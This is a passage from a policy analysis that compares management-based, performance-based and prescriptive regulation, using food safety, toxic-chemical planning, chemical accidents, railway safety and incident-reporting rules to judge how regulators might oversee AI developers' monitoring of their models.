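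The most serious difficulty is in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, where a regulator that can't measure the result and doesn't know which steps work may not be able to recognise a good plan either. Coglianese and Lazer concede in their conclusion that the same conditions may make it harder to determine what "good management" is. Their case for management-based rules is partly a process of elimination. They recommend such rules, "if nowhere else", where the alternatives are not feasible, but that doesn't show the rules will work there. The National Academies similarly tell regulators considering flexible rules to take into account their own ability to enforce them through audits and inspections.

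### Will the company look, and will it act?

Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to work out what a management-based rule has to enforce. The company makes two decisions. It first decides whether to plan, which includes studying its risks, and then whether to carry out the plan. The model has five quantities:

- Cp is the cost of planning, which the company knows from the start.
- M is the company's payoff from carrying out the plan, after all costs and benefits. It can be negative, and the company learns its value only by planning.
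- E(M) is the payoff the company expects before it plans.
- P1 is the expected penalty for not planning.
- P2 is the expected penalty for planning and then not acting.

An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A company with a one-in-ten chance of having to pay a $1 million fine faces an expected penalty of $100,000.

A company that cares only about money will carry out its plan if M > −P2, meaning that acting costs it less than the penalty for not acting. It will make a plan in the first place if E(M) − Cp > −P1.

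The model fits a factory neatly, because the study of hazards comes before the spending on equipment. For monitoring, "planning" has to include reading the logs and tracing failures as well as writing a plan, because this is how the company learns what is wrong. "Carrying out the plan" then means fixing what it finds. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish four situations, which the medical chatbot can illustrate:

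| Scenario | Before looking | After looking | Duties to enforce | A chatbot example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | E(M) − Cp > 0 | M > 0 | None | Outages, which are cheap to detect and drive away paying customers |
| B | E(M) − Cp < 0 | M > 0 | Planning | Errors in a rarely used language, which are expensive to find but cheap to correct |
| C | E(M) − Cp > 0 | M < 0 | Acting | A flattering tone that the company discovers while studying how to keep users, and that it would lose subscribers by changing |
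| D | E(M) − Cp < 0 | M < 0 | Both | Wrong doses, which take doctors to find and money to fix, and which families never trace to the chatbot |

Governments and others who set up voluntary environmental schemes hope that companies are in scenario A. In scenario B, a company would benefit from acting but doesn't expect the benefit to justify the cost of looking for it. Managers may also stop looking for improvements once things seem good enough. A planning mandate makes them look, and self-interest then leads them to act on what they find. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which requires firms to plan but not to act, relies on this.

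The regulator's job is fairly easy in scenario B. It can check whether the company hired people with the right training and whether they studied the causes of the hazards. A company in scenario C needs no encouragement to study the hazards but will be tempted to hide what it finds. The regulator therefore needs to see the company's data, have enough expertise to tell whether the plan matches it, and check that the company has done the work. Coglianese and Lazer suggest penalties for falsifying data, protection for whistleblowers and independent measurement of some of the data.

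They think scenario D is probably the most common, and it is the hardest to regulate. If the regulator can't judge the planning, companies will write the plans that are cheapest to carry out. If it can judge only the planning, companies will write good plans and leave the expensive parts undone. Food safety is an example of scenario D because it is hard to trace an illness to a particular plant, so the plant that caused it may lose very little.

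### How a duty to fix problems can discourage looking for them

Requiring a company to act on its findings also changes its incentive to look for them. Suppose a company thinks a study has a 10% chance of revealing a change worth $1 million to it. With no regulation, E(M) is 10% of $1 million, or $100,000, so the company will pay for the study if it costs less than that.

If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a problem whose solution benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the company to spend $2 million on it, E(M) falls by $200,000 to minus $100,000. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the company will then choose not to do the study, so the public loses the $2 million repair and the company misses the improvement that would have paid for itself.

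If the study costs $50,000, the company expects to lose $150,000 in total by doing it. It will do the study only if P1, the expected penalty for not looking, is more than $150,000. If a company that doesn't look has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 million. A subsidy alone wouldn't solve the problem, because even if the government paid the whole $50,000, the company would still expect to lose $100,000 by learning the answer.

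The example assumes that the regulator really can force the company to spend the $2 million. In the model, this requires an expected penalty of more than $2 million for failing to act. Smaller penalties have a different effect:

| Expected penalty for not fixing the problem (P2) | What the company does if it finds the $2 million problem | E(M) | Expected penalty needed to make it look (P1) |
|---|---|---|---|
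| None | Leaves it alone | $100,000 | None |
| $1 million | Accepts the penalty | $0 | More than $50,000 |
| More than $2 million | Fixes it | −$100,000 | More than $150,000 |

If there is no penalty for ignoring known problems, the company at least does the study and makes the improvement that benefits itself, but it does neither if it faces an expected penalty of $1 million and has no duty to look for problems. A moderate penalty can therefore be worse than none, unless the regulator also enforces a duty to look.

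These figures leave out some reasons to look for faults. A company that finds a fault early may avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, which would raise E(M). The figures also treat looking as a single decision, but a company can look hard in some places and avoid others. A chatbot developer could read thousands of conversations a day about colds and sprained ankles, where mistakes are easy to correct, and very few about drug interactions. Coglianese and Lazer share this worry. Management-based rules rely on companies to find hazards that outsiders would miss, which are also the hazards a company can most easily leave out of its plan.

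*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) describes a similar problem with disclosure. In its model, firms can choose to acquire information about their products' risks. For any given amount of knowledge, consumers are better off if firms have to disclose it. But firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold bad news, and the extra knowledge can make society better off. This holds if firms are not liable for harm or are liable only when negligent, but not under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Buyers who expect full compensation presumably have little reason to avoid a riskier product, so the firm has little to lose by disclosing the risk.

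This suggests that a duty to report needs a duty to search alongside it, not that reporting duties should be abolished. Polinsky and Shavell compare disclosure rules in a setting where firms decide how much to find out, and a government can also require them to look. The American state laws are weak on this point because they require reports but specify no method of finding incidents.

A government could also limit how a company's own findings can be used against it. Regulators have tried to reassure firms that they generally won't use internal environmental audits against them, and the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would give similar protection to the contents of incident reports. Such protection encourages firms to look for problems, but it can also weaken the pressure to fix them. The bill's exception for responding to a danger should preserve some of that pressure.

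### How much detail to write down

A government must also decide how precisely to word a rule, whichever kind it chooses. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead compare two rules about plants beside railway tracks. One requires the railway to control them so that they do not become "a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", and the other to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both rules are performance-based, but an inspector must use judgement to enforce the first and can enforce the second just by measuring the distance.

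Vague wording is hard to enforce fairly, and an inspector who has grown too close to a company can interpret it in the company's favour. But detailed wording takes away some of the freedom that a management-based rule is meant to give companies.

Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), explains why drafters can't escape this trade-off by choosing their words more carefully. People want a precise rule to be transparent (everyone understands its words in the same way), accessible (it is easy to apply to a particular case), and congruent (it produces the results its author intended).

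Diver's example is a rule for when airline pilots must retire. Suppose the regulator wants pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of accidents they cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. A rule that retires everyone at 60 is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some dangerous younger ones keep flying. A rule against flying with an "unreasonable risk of an accident" seems closer to the aim, but people will disagree about what it means. A set of tables covering factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight might identify the dangerous pilots accurately, but would be tedious to use. Adding exceptions to the age limit doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to define who qualifies. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots would again be vague, and one for pilots who can run five miles in 40 minutes would be easy to verify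 but have little to do with their ability to fly.

Rules about monitoring have the same problem. "Grade 1,000 conversations a day" is clear, but the sample may not contain the dangerous conversations. "Monitor appropriately" would cover them all if everyone agreed on what was appropriate. A table of sample sizes for every language, subject and type of user might work better than either, but it could become outdated when the developer changes the model.

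Companies are more likely to comply with a precise rule because they know what it requires and can see that an inspector would catch a violation, though compliance can fall again if the rule is so long that it's hard to navigate. Precise rules also lead to fewer disputes. But they cost more to research and agree on, and they replace mistakes in interpreting a vague rule with mistakes in writing a precise one.

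Diver expects clear rules to be most useful where violations are easy to conceal, as in overfishing, or where officials must settle many cases. He expects flexible or intricate rules to be better where treating a case wrongly would have very serious consequences. These considerations conflict in monitoring. A company can easily conceal that nobody read the logs, which is a reason to specify how many it must read. But the worst failures could be missed if the sampling method is badly chosen, so there is also a reason to let the company change it.

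Legislatures also have a reason to be vague, because many people with different views must agree on the text. This may partly explain why the state laws on frontier AI list the subjects a framework must cover but give little detail about methods. If so, their vagueness is only weak evidence that vague duties are best.

### When is it cheaper to decide in advance?

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when the law gets its detailed content. With what lawyers call a rule, the government settles the detail before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, a court or regulator settles it afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create. Standards usually cost more to use, because each company has to predict what the court or regulator will decide, and the court or regulator then has to decide it. Companies are also more likely to comply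 when they can find out cheaply what the law requires. Timing is separate from complexity, since a single retirement age and long medical tables both settle the detail in advance.

Detail is therefore worth writing in advance when enough decisions will use it. Suppose it would cost a regulator an extra $5 million to work out exactly how developers should sample conversations, and the detailed rule would save $50,000 in legal and expert time whenever someone had to decide whether a company's sampling was adequate. The rule would pay for itself after 100 decisions. If changes in technology forced the regulator to repeat the work every year, it would need 100 decisions a year. If differences between companies required five versions of the rule, each costing $5 million, it would need 500. Differences between companies count against prescriptive rules here, as in Coglianese and Lazer's table,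 because the regulator gets less use out of each rule. The calculation leaves out the harm from a badly written rule or a badly judged case, which could easily be larger than the administrative costs.

A management-based rule doesn't fit neatly on either side of Kaplow's distinction, because the details are set before the company acts, but the company writes them. Checking that the company follows its plan therefore takes little work, but judging whether the plan is reasonable takes a lot, and the regulator has to do it again for every company. That work may be worthwhile if the companies are different. If they are alike, they are all paying to solve the same problem, and some small firms would rather have the government tell them what to do.

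Some prescriptive rules get some of the flexibility of management-based rules through an equivalency clause, which lets a company use another method if it can show comparable results. For example, a developer might have to grade 1,000 conversations a day unless it could prove that its own method caught at least as many dangerous answers. This gives small companies a clear default and leaves room for better methods. But somebody has to measure how many dangerous answers each method catches, so the clause is least useful where results are hardest to measure.

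The regulator could also approve each plan before the company uses it. Coglianese and Lazer think this may help when it is hard to write the criteria in advance, when companies might treat planning as a paper exercise, or when the regulator has expertise to share. Inspections are still needed later, and approving plans takes a lot of staff time when there are many sites. Approving the plans of a handful of large AI developers would take much less time than approving those of a country's fish processors, provided the regulator employed people who could recognise a bad monitoring plan.

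## Have management-based rules reduced harm in other industries?

Some management-based rules have probably reduced harm, but the evidence is thin given how popular these rules are. Two studies with comparison groups, one of toxic chemicals and one of fruit juice, found improvements after governments required companies to plan. For meat and for chemical accidents, the main figures only compare the years before and after a rule, when other things were changing too. The failures are better documented, because auditors and accident investigators read the companies' files and found plans that left out obvious hazards or that nobody followed.

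### HACCP inside a plant

Before HACCP, American meat inspectors relied on sight, touch and smell to check carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that doesn't detect *Salmonella*. Laboratory tests can detect it, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that plants sometimes have to ship perishable food before the results arrive. Contamination also varies within a single batch, so one clean sample is weak evidence that the rest is clean. HACCP therefore concentrates on the production steps that determine whether food is safe.

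*Meat and Poultry* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, lists the seven parts that every HACCP plan must contain. In a plant that cooks and slices turkey, they might work like this:

1. The plant lists the hazards that are reasonably likely to occur, such as *Salmonella* in the raw turkey and metal chips from the slicing blades.
2. It identifies the critical control points, where it can deal with those hazards. The oven kills the *Salmonella*, and a metal detector finds the chips.
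3. It sets a critical limit for each point, such as 74°C at the centre of the thickest piece.
4. It decides how to monitor the limit. A worker might put a thermometer into one piece from every batch.
5. It decides what to do when a reading misses the limit. A batch that reached only 68°C goes back into the oven or into the bin, and somebody finds out why the oven was too cool.
6. It verifies that the whole system produces safe food, for example by checking the thermometers and testing some finished slices for bacteria.
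7. It keeps records of the readings, the faults and the repairs.

As with the chatbot rule, checking the records is easy, but it takes someone who knows microbiology to decide whether 74°C is the right limit or whether the plant should have listed *Listeria* in the slicing room as a hazard. A chatbot developer could copy all seven steps but would have more trouble setting the limits. Microbiologists know what temperature kills *Salmonella*, but nobody has found a filter setting that reliably stops a chatbot from recommending the wrong dose.

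The Department of Agriculture (USDA) used the plants' records, but its inspectors also tested samples of raw meat for *Salmonella*. They tested the samples in sets, which ranged from 51 samples for chickens to 82 for steers and heifers, and no more than 1% of the steer carcasses in a set could test positive. The department also banned visible faeces on carcasses. American meat plants have therefore worked under a management-based rule and several performance-based rules at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused any reduction in harm.

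### Planning to use fewer toxic chemicals

Massachusetts adopted its planning law in 1989 as a compromise. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the law to a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in the town of Woburn, which many residents blamed on toxic contamination. Environmental activists seemed likely to win a ban on a broad range of chemicals, so industry negotiated a law that required planning instead. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but firms don't have to show it to the public.

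The law doesn't require plants to act on their plans, but in a 1997 survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of the plants that responded said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified while planning. This is encouraging, but a plant that replaced one solvent and ignored nine larger projects would count toward the 80%. The survey also relied on self-reports and doesn't show how many of the projects would have happened without the law.

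The state's own figures have a similar problem. Massachusetts reported that firms cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41% between 1990 and 1999, and that toxic emissions fell by 87%, more than the national average. But emissions also fell faster than average in many other New England states, including some without a comparable law, so some of the decline in Massachusetts may have been due to regional changes rather than planning.

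Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, dealt with this problem by comparing plants that were subject to a planning law with plants that were not. Fourteen states adopted such laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and Bennear tracked changes at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country. Suppose the average plant in a planning state cut its releases by 50,000 pounds while similar plants elsewhere cut theirs by 30,000. The comparison would attribute 20,000 pounds of the cut to the law, because the plant would presumably have cut the other 30,000 anyway.

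Plants that had to plan reduced their releases by more than other plants. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* describes an earlier version of the research, in which the difference was nearly 60,000 pounds per plant. Plants that had to plan were also more likely to practice source reduction, which means creating less waste instead of treating it afterwards.

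This is the best evidence that a planning mandate can change what companies do. It avoids a form of selection bias common in voluntary schemes, where the firms that join may already have careful managers. The law applied whether or not a plant's managers cared about pollution. But the states that chose to pass these laws may have differed from the rest. Massachusetts, for example, had unusually strong environmental activists, who could have pressured plants directly. Following the same plants over time removes differences that stay constant, but not the effect of a local campaign that grew stronger just as the law took effect.

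The data have their own weaknesses. Plants count their own releases and report them to a public database, the federal Toxics Release Inventory. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount of it. Total weight is also a rough measure of harm, since a pound of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a pound of another.

Self-reporting could bias the result in either direction. A plant that studies its chemicals properly for the first time may discover leaks it had never counted, so its reported releases would rise even if it was polluting less. A plant under pressure to show progress might report less than it released. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* similarly notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. For false reports to explain Bennear's result, plants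 in the planning states would have had to start under-reporting by more than plants elsewhere after the laws took effect. That is possible, but under-reporting by companies in general would not be enough to explain the result.

Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied a broader group of state pollution-prevention programmes, using data from nearly 6,500 plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003. They estimated that the programmes cut the average plant's releases by 11% to 15%. The programmes offered technical advice, training, grants and awards, and some charged filing fees or penalised plants that didn't report. The study helps in judging the first test of planning mandates, but it isn't a second test of them, because it covers this broader mix of measures.

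One of its findings suggests that Bennear may have underestimated the effect. Plants seemed to learn from programmes in other states, mainly through contacts within their own industry. If a paint factory in Ohio copied an idea from one in Massachusetts, the comparison group would improve too, and the planning law's effect would look smaller than it was.

Other findings are less favourable. Technical advice reduced releases only of chemicals that weren't already conventionally regulated. Fees and reporting penalties affected only the chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Bui and Kapon also point out that chemicals covered by the Clean Air Act, which generally imposes technology standards, made up about half of all reported releases by weight. If the Act affected plants more strongly in states with planning laws, researchers who measure total releases could wrongly attribute the Act's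 reductions to those laws.

### Juice

The FDA extended HACCP to fruit juice after several outbreaks, including one in 1996 in which *E. coli* in apple cider killed one person and caused kidney failure in others. The rule applied to large producers from 2002, medium ones from 2003 and small ones from 2004. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) used outbreak data from 1998 to 2008 to measure the change in illnesses from juice against the change in a comparison group. It estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and that its benefits compared favourably with its cost.

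These figures come from state and local health departments, which investigate outbreaks and report them to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whereas Bennear's come from the companies. A juice plant therefore can't improve these numbers by changing how it reports.

However, Minor and Parrett's estimate of the illnesses prevented looks large beside the number reported. *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005* (Vojdani, Beuchat and Tauxe, 2008) found 21 outbreaks in those eleven years, with 1,366 illnesses, or about 124 a year. The estimate is about four times that annual average. Outbreaks fell from about 2.1 a year before 2002 to 1.5 a year afterwards, but they were bigger, so reported illnesses rose slightly, from about 118 a year to 136.

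The two studies measure slightly different things. Minor and Parrett looked at "juice-bearing products", while Vojdani and colleagues left out lemonade, punch and other drinks in which juice is only one ingredient. Minor and Parrett also estimated what would have happened without the rule, which could be worse than what happened before it. With so few outbreaks, one contaminated batch can change the results a lot. A single outbreak in 1999 made 398 people ill. Minor and Parrett's estimate is also far below the FDA's 2001 forecast that the rule would prevent at least 6,000 illnesses a year, though that figure presumably included illnesses nobody would report.

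The six outbreaks from 2002 to 2005 are more informative than the totals:

| Year | People ill | Did the rule cover the producer? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 3 | No | Campers made untreated cider for themselves |
| 2003 | 144 | Yes | The producer's ozone treatment was too weak |
| 2003 | 10 | Yes | Something, probably a chemical, got into the juice in a classroom |
| 2004 | 213 | No | An orchard sold untreated cider directly to customers |
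| 2005 | 152 | Yes | The plant had a validated plan but didn't follow it |
| 2005 | 21 | Yes | Unopened containers had high levels of yeast; the cause is unknown |

More than half of these 543 people drank juice from two producers that the rule covered but that weren't complying with it. Most of the others fell ill from exempt juice. None of the outbreaks clearly began at a plant that was following the rule. This is consistent with the rule working when companies obeyed it, although six outbreaks are too few to establish that. The 2005 orange juice outbreak also illustrates the difference between a planning mandate and an implementation mandate, because 152 people became ill even though the producer had satisfied the planning mandate.

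The juice rule isn't purely management-based either. As FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HAACP)* (2001) explains, a producer must also achieve a "5-log reduction" in the most relevant germ, which means leaving no more than one in 100,000 alive. The producer can pasteurise the juice or use another method, provided it can prove that the method works.

Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critical account by someone who attended an FDA meeting on the rule, credits the heat treatment: "The solution was not HACCP, it was pasteurization." The outbreak records offer some support, because the juice was unpasteurised in all 12 of the 15 pre-2002 outbreaks for which investigators knew whether it had been treated this way. If this critic is right, the FDA could have achieved much of the benefit with a prescriptive rule to pasteurise, or with the 5-log standard alone.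 The hazard analysis may still have helped with problems that pasteurisation doesn't solve, such as contamination after treatment. In 2000, before the rule applied, 88 people became ill from orange juice that one plant had treated under a validated 5-log plan and then sent to another plant for mixing and bottling.

### Meat became cleaner, but many plans were poor

After HACCP took effect in meat and poultry plants between 1998 and 2000, the USDA found *Salmonella* less often. Coglianese and Lazer report reductions of about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Between 1996 and 2001, the CDC also recorded a 23% fall in illnesses from the seven kinds of foodborne bacteria it tracks.

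One strength of the *Salmonella* figures is that government inspectors took the samples. But there was no comparison group of plants without HACCP, and the USDA introduced its *Salmonella* limits as part of the same reform, so a plant might have cleaned its equipment because of its hazard analysis or because it was about to fail a test. The CDC figure is even weaker evidence about meat, because people also catch these bacteria from eggs, vegetables and other food. Coglianese and Lazer themselves describe such data as "at best a limited estimate".

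Official audits from the same years make it harder to credit the plans with reducing harm. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation of the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point System* (2000) covered 15 plants. The auditors saw no flagrant hygiene violations and thought industry and government were both making progress, but 14 of the 15 plants had at least one incomplete plan.

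Some of the omissions were convenient for the plants, because inspectors based their oversight on each plant's plan and had less to check when it left out a control point. The government's model plan for fully cooked products had seven critical control points, while most plants making those products listed only one or two. One plant knew that dangerous microbes could grow if its cold store became too warm, and monitored the temperature, but hadn't listed it as a control point. Another plant promised "zero tolerance" for a fault in its plan but allowed three faults before anyone had to act.

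The plants had to tell the government about a test only if it confirmed a specific dangerous germ in the product. Many therefore ran a general test for a broad family of bacteria and, when it came back positive, didn't run the more specific test. This is a real example of the problem in Coglianese and Lazer's model, where a duty to act on bad news gives a company a reason to avoid finding it. The USDA could have removed much of the incentive by requiring plants to report every positive result, as the Inspector General recommended.

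### Inspectors who couldn't judge the plans

Government inspectors were poorly prepared to notice these gaps. GAO found in 2002 that the USDA did not expect its inspectors to decide whether a plan was scientifically sound, because they lacked the expertise. The department had around 7,500 inspectors for about 5,000 plants, but too few who could read a hazard analysis and see what was missing. It had begun to train specialists for this work, but had only about 6% of the number it needed.

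The inspectors' union gave a less flattering explanation. In a statement from the campaign group Public Citizen, a union official said inspectors had repeatedly asked for training in judging company plans and the agency had told them this was not the government's role.

In 2000 and 2001, specialists examined 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44 of them. In 42 plants, the hazard analysis was incomplete. These figures overstate how bad the average plant was, because the department chose plants with serious safety problems for these reviews. But it also checked random samples of plants, and the results from three districts were not much better. In about 91% of these sampled plants, the regular inspectors had failed to record shortcomings in basic requirements, such as having evidence to support the hazard analysis. Across the country, inspectors recorded no HACCP violations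 in 55% of plants in 2001, which surprised the officials in charge when GAO told them. One official said that inspectors who found nothing for a whole year might not understand their job.

A low number of recorded violations can therefore mean either that plants are safe or that inspectors don't know what to look for. A regulator that counts violations can't tell which unless it sometimes sends more expert inspectors to check the same plants.

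Enforcement was also slow when inspectors found a problem. One plant had 109 repeated violations. Plants that failed two sets of *Salmonella* tests in a row took an average of 20 months from the first failure until they passed. The department could stop a plant from operating by suspending inspections, but it usually put the suspension on hold, often on the same day. Its guidance allowed holds of up to 90 days, but they averaged ten months in three districts.

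Part of the difficulty was that the rules didn't define failure clearly. GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (1999) notes that the USDA could declare a plant's HACCP system a failure after repeated violations, but that the rules never specified how many violations, or what kind, this would take. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that records were also inconsistent because every plant has its own plan, so each violation depends on its context and is hard to enter in a standard database. A prescriptive rule would have made violations easier to count. The USDA could also have kept the management-based rule and required a review of the plan after a fixed number of repeat violations.

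A federal appeals court then weakened the most objective part of the system, the *Salmonella* limits. It ruled in 2001 that they went beyond the USDA's legal powers, partly because meat might already be contaminated when it reached a processing plant. The plant in that case argued, in effect, that the government was measuring a result the plant didn't fully control. An AI developer could make a similar argument about harm that occurs after a deployer has changed the instructions given to the developer's model.

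Seafood plants had much less supervision than meat plants. The FDA visited fish processors about once a year and inspected one product line. In about half of the visits that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that didn't comply with it. But sanitary practices had improved, so the rule may have helped even though it was badly enforced.

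### Chemical accidents

It is harder to tell whether management-based rules have reduced harm at chemical plants, because the worst accidents are rare. The United States introduced its rules after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a rule to protect workers in 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency issued a similar rule, the one that lists eight subjects for operating procedures, in 1996 to protect the public. OSHA's rule covers more than 25,000 facilities and requires companies to audit their own compliance every three years.

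Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that the rules improved safety practices, and say that both industry and unions support them. Their main figure is a 40% fall in the chemical industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997. But OSHA issued its rule halfway through that decade, and the environmental rule came near the end. The industry's trade association also started its own safety programme, Responsible Care, around the time Congress was debating the issue. The decline could be due to the regulations, the voluntary programme, better equipment or luck.

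A larger analysis, by Paul Kleindorfer at the University of Pennsylvania, covered nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 facilities. According to Coglianese and Nash's summary, economic conditions, regulation and pressure from local communities all influenced how often accidents and injuries happened. These findings help explain why some facilities have more accidents than others, but they don't show how many accidents the planning rules prevented.

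Even a perfect study might not settle the question. Preventing one disaster on the scale of Bhopal would probably justify the cost of the rules, but a prevented disaster doesn't appear in the data. Small leaks are common enough to count, but preventing them may require different measures from preventing catastrophes. Anyone who tries to judge California's AI law by the catastrophes it prevents will face the same difficulty.

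### Plans that existed mostly on paper

California has required nearly all employers to have a written injury and illness prevention programme since 1991. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2012), by Mendeloff and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, found that inspectors often checked only the written programme, not whether the employer was carrying it out. The most common violation was not having a written programme, and injuries did not fall noticeably after inspectors cited employers for this.

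Citations for more specific failures had better results. When inspectors cited employers for failing to train workers, correct hazards or investigate injuries, injury rates fell by more than 20% over the next two years. But only about 5% of inspections led to such citations.

The most natural explanation for these results is that an employer cited for a missing document can download a template and fill in the company's name, while one cited for failing to investigate injuries has to start investigating them. But employers cited for specific failures may also have been more dangerous to begin with, and so had more room to improve. Workplaces also tend to have fewer injuries after an unusually bad year, whatever the inspector does. This tendency should affect both groups of employers to some extent, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

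Canada's experience with railways was much worse. Its government began requiring railway companies to run safety management systems in 2001. In July 2013, an unattended train carrying crude oil rolled down a hill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that the company, the Montreal, Maine and Atlantic Railway, had written a safety management system in 2002 but didn't start using it until 2010, and that the system still wasn't working effectively at the time of the accident. The regulator, Transport Canada, didn't audit the system until 2010 either, even though its inspections had given it reasons to worry.

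A working safety management system might have detected that employees weren't securing parked trains properly. The engineer had applied seven handbrakes, which were not enough to hold the train once its air brakes lost pressure. Within weeks of the disaster, Transport Canada ordered railways to put at least two people on trains carrying tank cars of dangerous goods and not to leave such trains unattended on a main track. These were prescriptive rules, and an inspector could check compliance without reading a safety plan. The government kept safety management systems but no longer relied on them to control a hazard that it now understood.

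The National Academies' 2018 report on high-hazard industries warned that a company can produce a plan to satisfy the regulator without changing how it works, and that a regulator with too few skilled people to look beyond the documents may not notice. The Canadian regulations did require implementation. The main problem was that nobody made the company comply for most of a decade.

### What the better results have in common

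A planning mandate on its own seems to work best when solutions save the company money, as Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts. Using less of an expensive chemical often does. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 manufacturing plants that shows the same pattern. Plants that had adopted environmental management systems because their customers required it reported more improvement than plants without such systems in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks, but not in other areas. Improvements in those three areas can all save a company money. However, the plants reported these results themselves, and managers who worked for months to install a system may be inclined to think it helped.

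When a solution costs more than it saves, a company needs another reason to adopt it. Many participants at the research conference behind Coglianese and Nash's article thought that the biggest environmental improvements require large investments or a different business strategy, and doubted that planning rules alone could bring these about. A study presented there attributed much of the improvement in the water quality of Boston's Charles River to inspections and enforcement that followed from the government's goals. The California results also suggest that enforcement has to reach what employers do, because employers will usually respond to a demand for a document by producing one.

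An independent measure of results helps the regulator see whether the plans are working. Health departments counted outbreaks from juice, and government inspectors tested meat for *Salmonella*. Neither measure was perfect, but a company couldn't change the results just by rewriting its plan. Expert inspectors can also notice a missing hazard before it harms anyone, which matters most for rare disasters, where results arrive too late. The USDA had *Salmonella* tests but too few expert inspectors, while Canada's railway regulator had clear warnings but was slow to audit the system that should have dealt with them.

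No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so it's hard to tell how much each contributes. Managers' attitudes may matter more than any of them. Robert Kagan of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues found that, among pulp and paper mills in four countries, those with committed managers polluted less than those whose managers complied reluctantly. Differences in attitude are especially likely to distort studies of voluntary schemes. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a programme run with the Environmental Protection Agency and reported big improvements, but many of these came before the programme began. Evidence from volunteers therefore probably overstates what the same management system would achieve at a company forced to adopt it.

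Even the studies with comparison groups don't test management-based rules against prescriptive ones, which is the comparison that matters most here. Bennear compared plants that had to plan with plants that did not, but both groups still had to obey the Clean Air Act and other conventional rules. The results therefore suggest only that adding a planning mandate to those rules can help.

The USDA came closer to a direct test with a pilot project that let plants' own employees examine each carcass while government inspectors checked their work. GAO concluded that the project could not show whether the new system performed as well as the old one, and GAO's *Food Safety* (2001) identified several problems with the design of the chicken pilot. About 70% of the inspectors and veterinarians GAO surveyed did think the new system was at least as good as traditional inspection, according to Government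 Executive's *Test of privatized meat inspection system called inconclusive* (2002).

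## How well do detailed reporting rules detect harm in other industries?

Detailed reporting rules work well for harm that somebody is bound to notice, such as a plane crash. They work much less well when the harm looks like ordinary bad luck, when the person who sees it has no duty to report it, or when a company can avoid fines most cheaply by reporting nearly everything. The American systems below mostly specify what people must report and by when, but contain much less about how hard anyone has to look for harm.

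| System | Trigger | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles | A crash with listed injuries or damage, if the system was in use within the previous 30 seconds | 5 days if severe; otherwise the 15th of the next month | Vehicle, software version, road conditions, damage, narrative |
| Drugs | A serious reaction that the label doesn't mention | 15 days for manufacturers; doctors and patients report voluntarily | Patient, reporter, drug, reaction |
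| Medical devices | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days for manufacturers; 5 working days if the danger is urgent | Device, event, outcome, manufacturer's findings |
| Banks | A transaction of $5,000 or more that looks criminal | 30 days, or 60 if there is no known suspect | Names, accounts, amounts, narrative |
| Aviation, mandatory | An accident or a listed serious incident | Immediate notice; written report within 10 days of an accident | Aircraft, crew, injuries, damage, narrative |
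| Aviation, voluntary | Anything a pilot, controller or mechanic considers unsafe | None, but reporting within 10 days can protect against penalties | Narrative, with names removed before publication |

### Crashes of automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021. Its order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, as in Waymo's robotaxis, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road.

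Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or sets off an air bag, or in which a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing, and companies must report most smaller crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. A late or untruthful report can cost a company $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

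This version is looser than the previous one, which gave companies one day to report a severe crash and had no $1,000 threshold. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information, which seems sensible. But Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* that the new order did not meaningfully address under-reporting.

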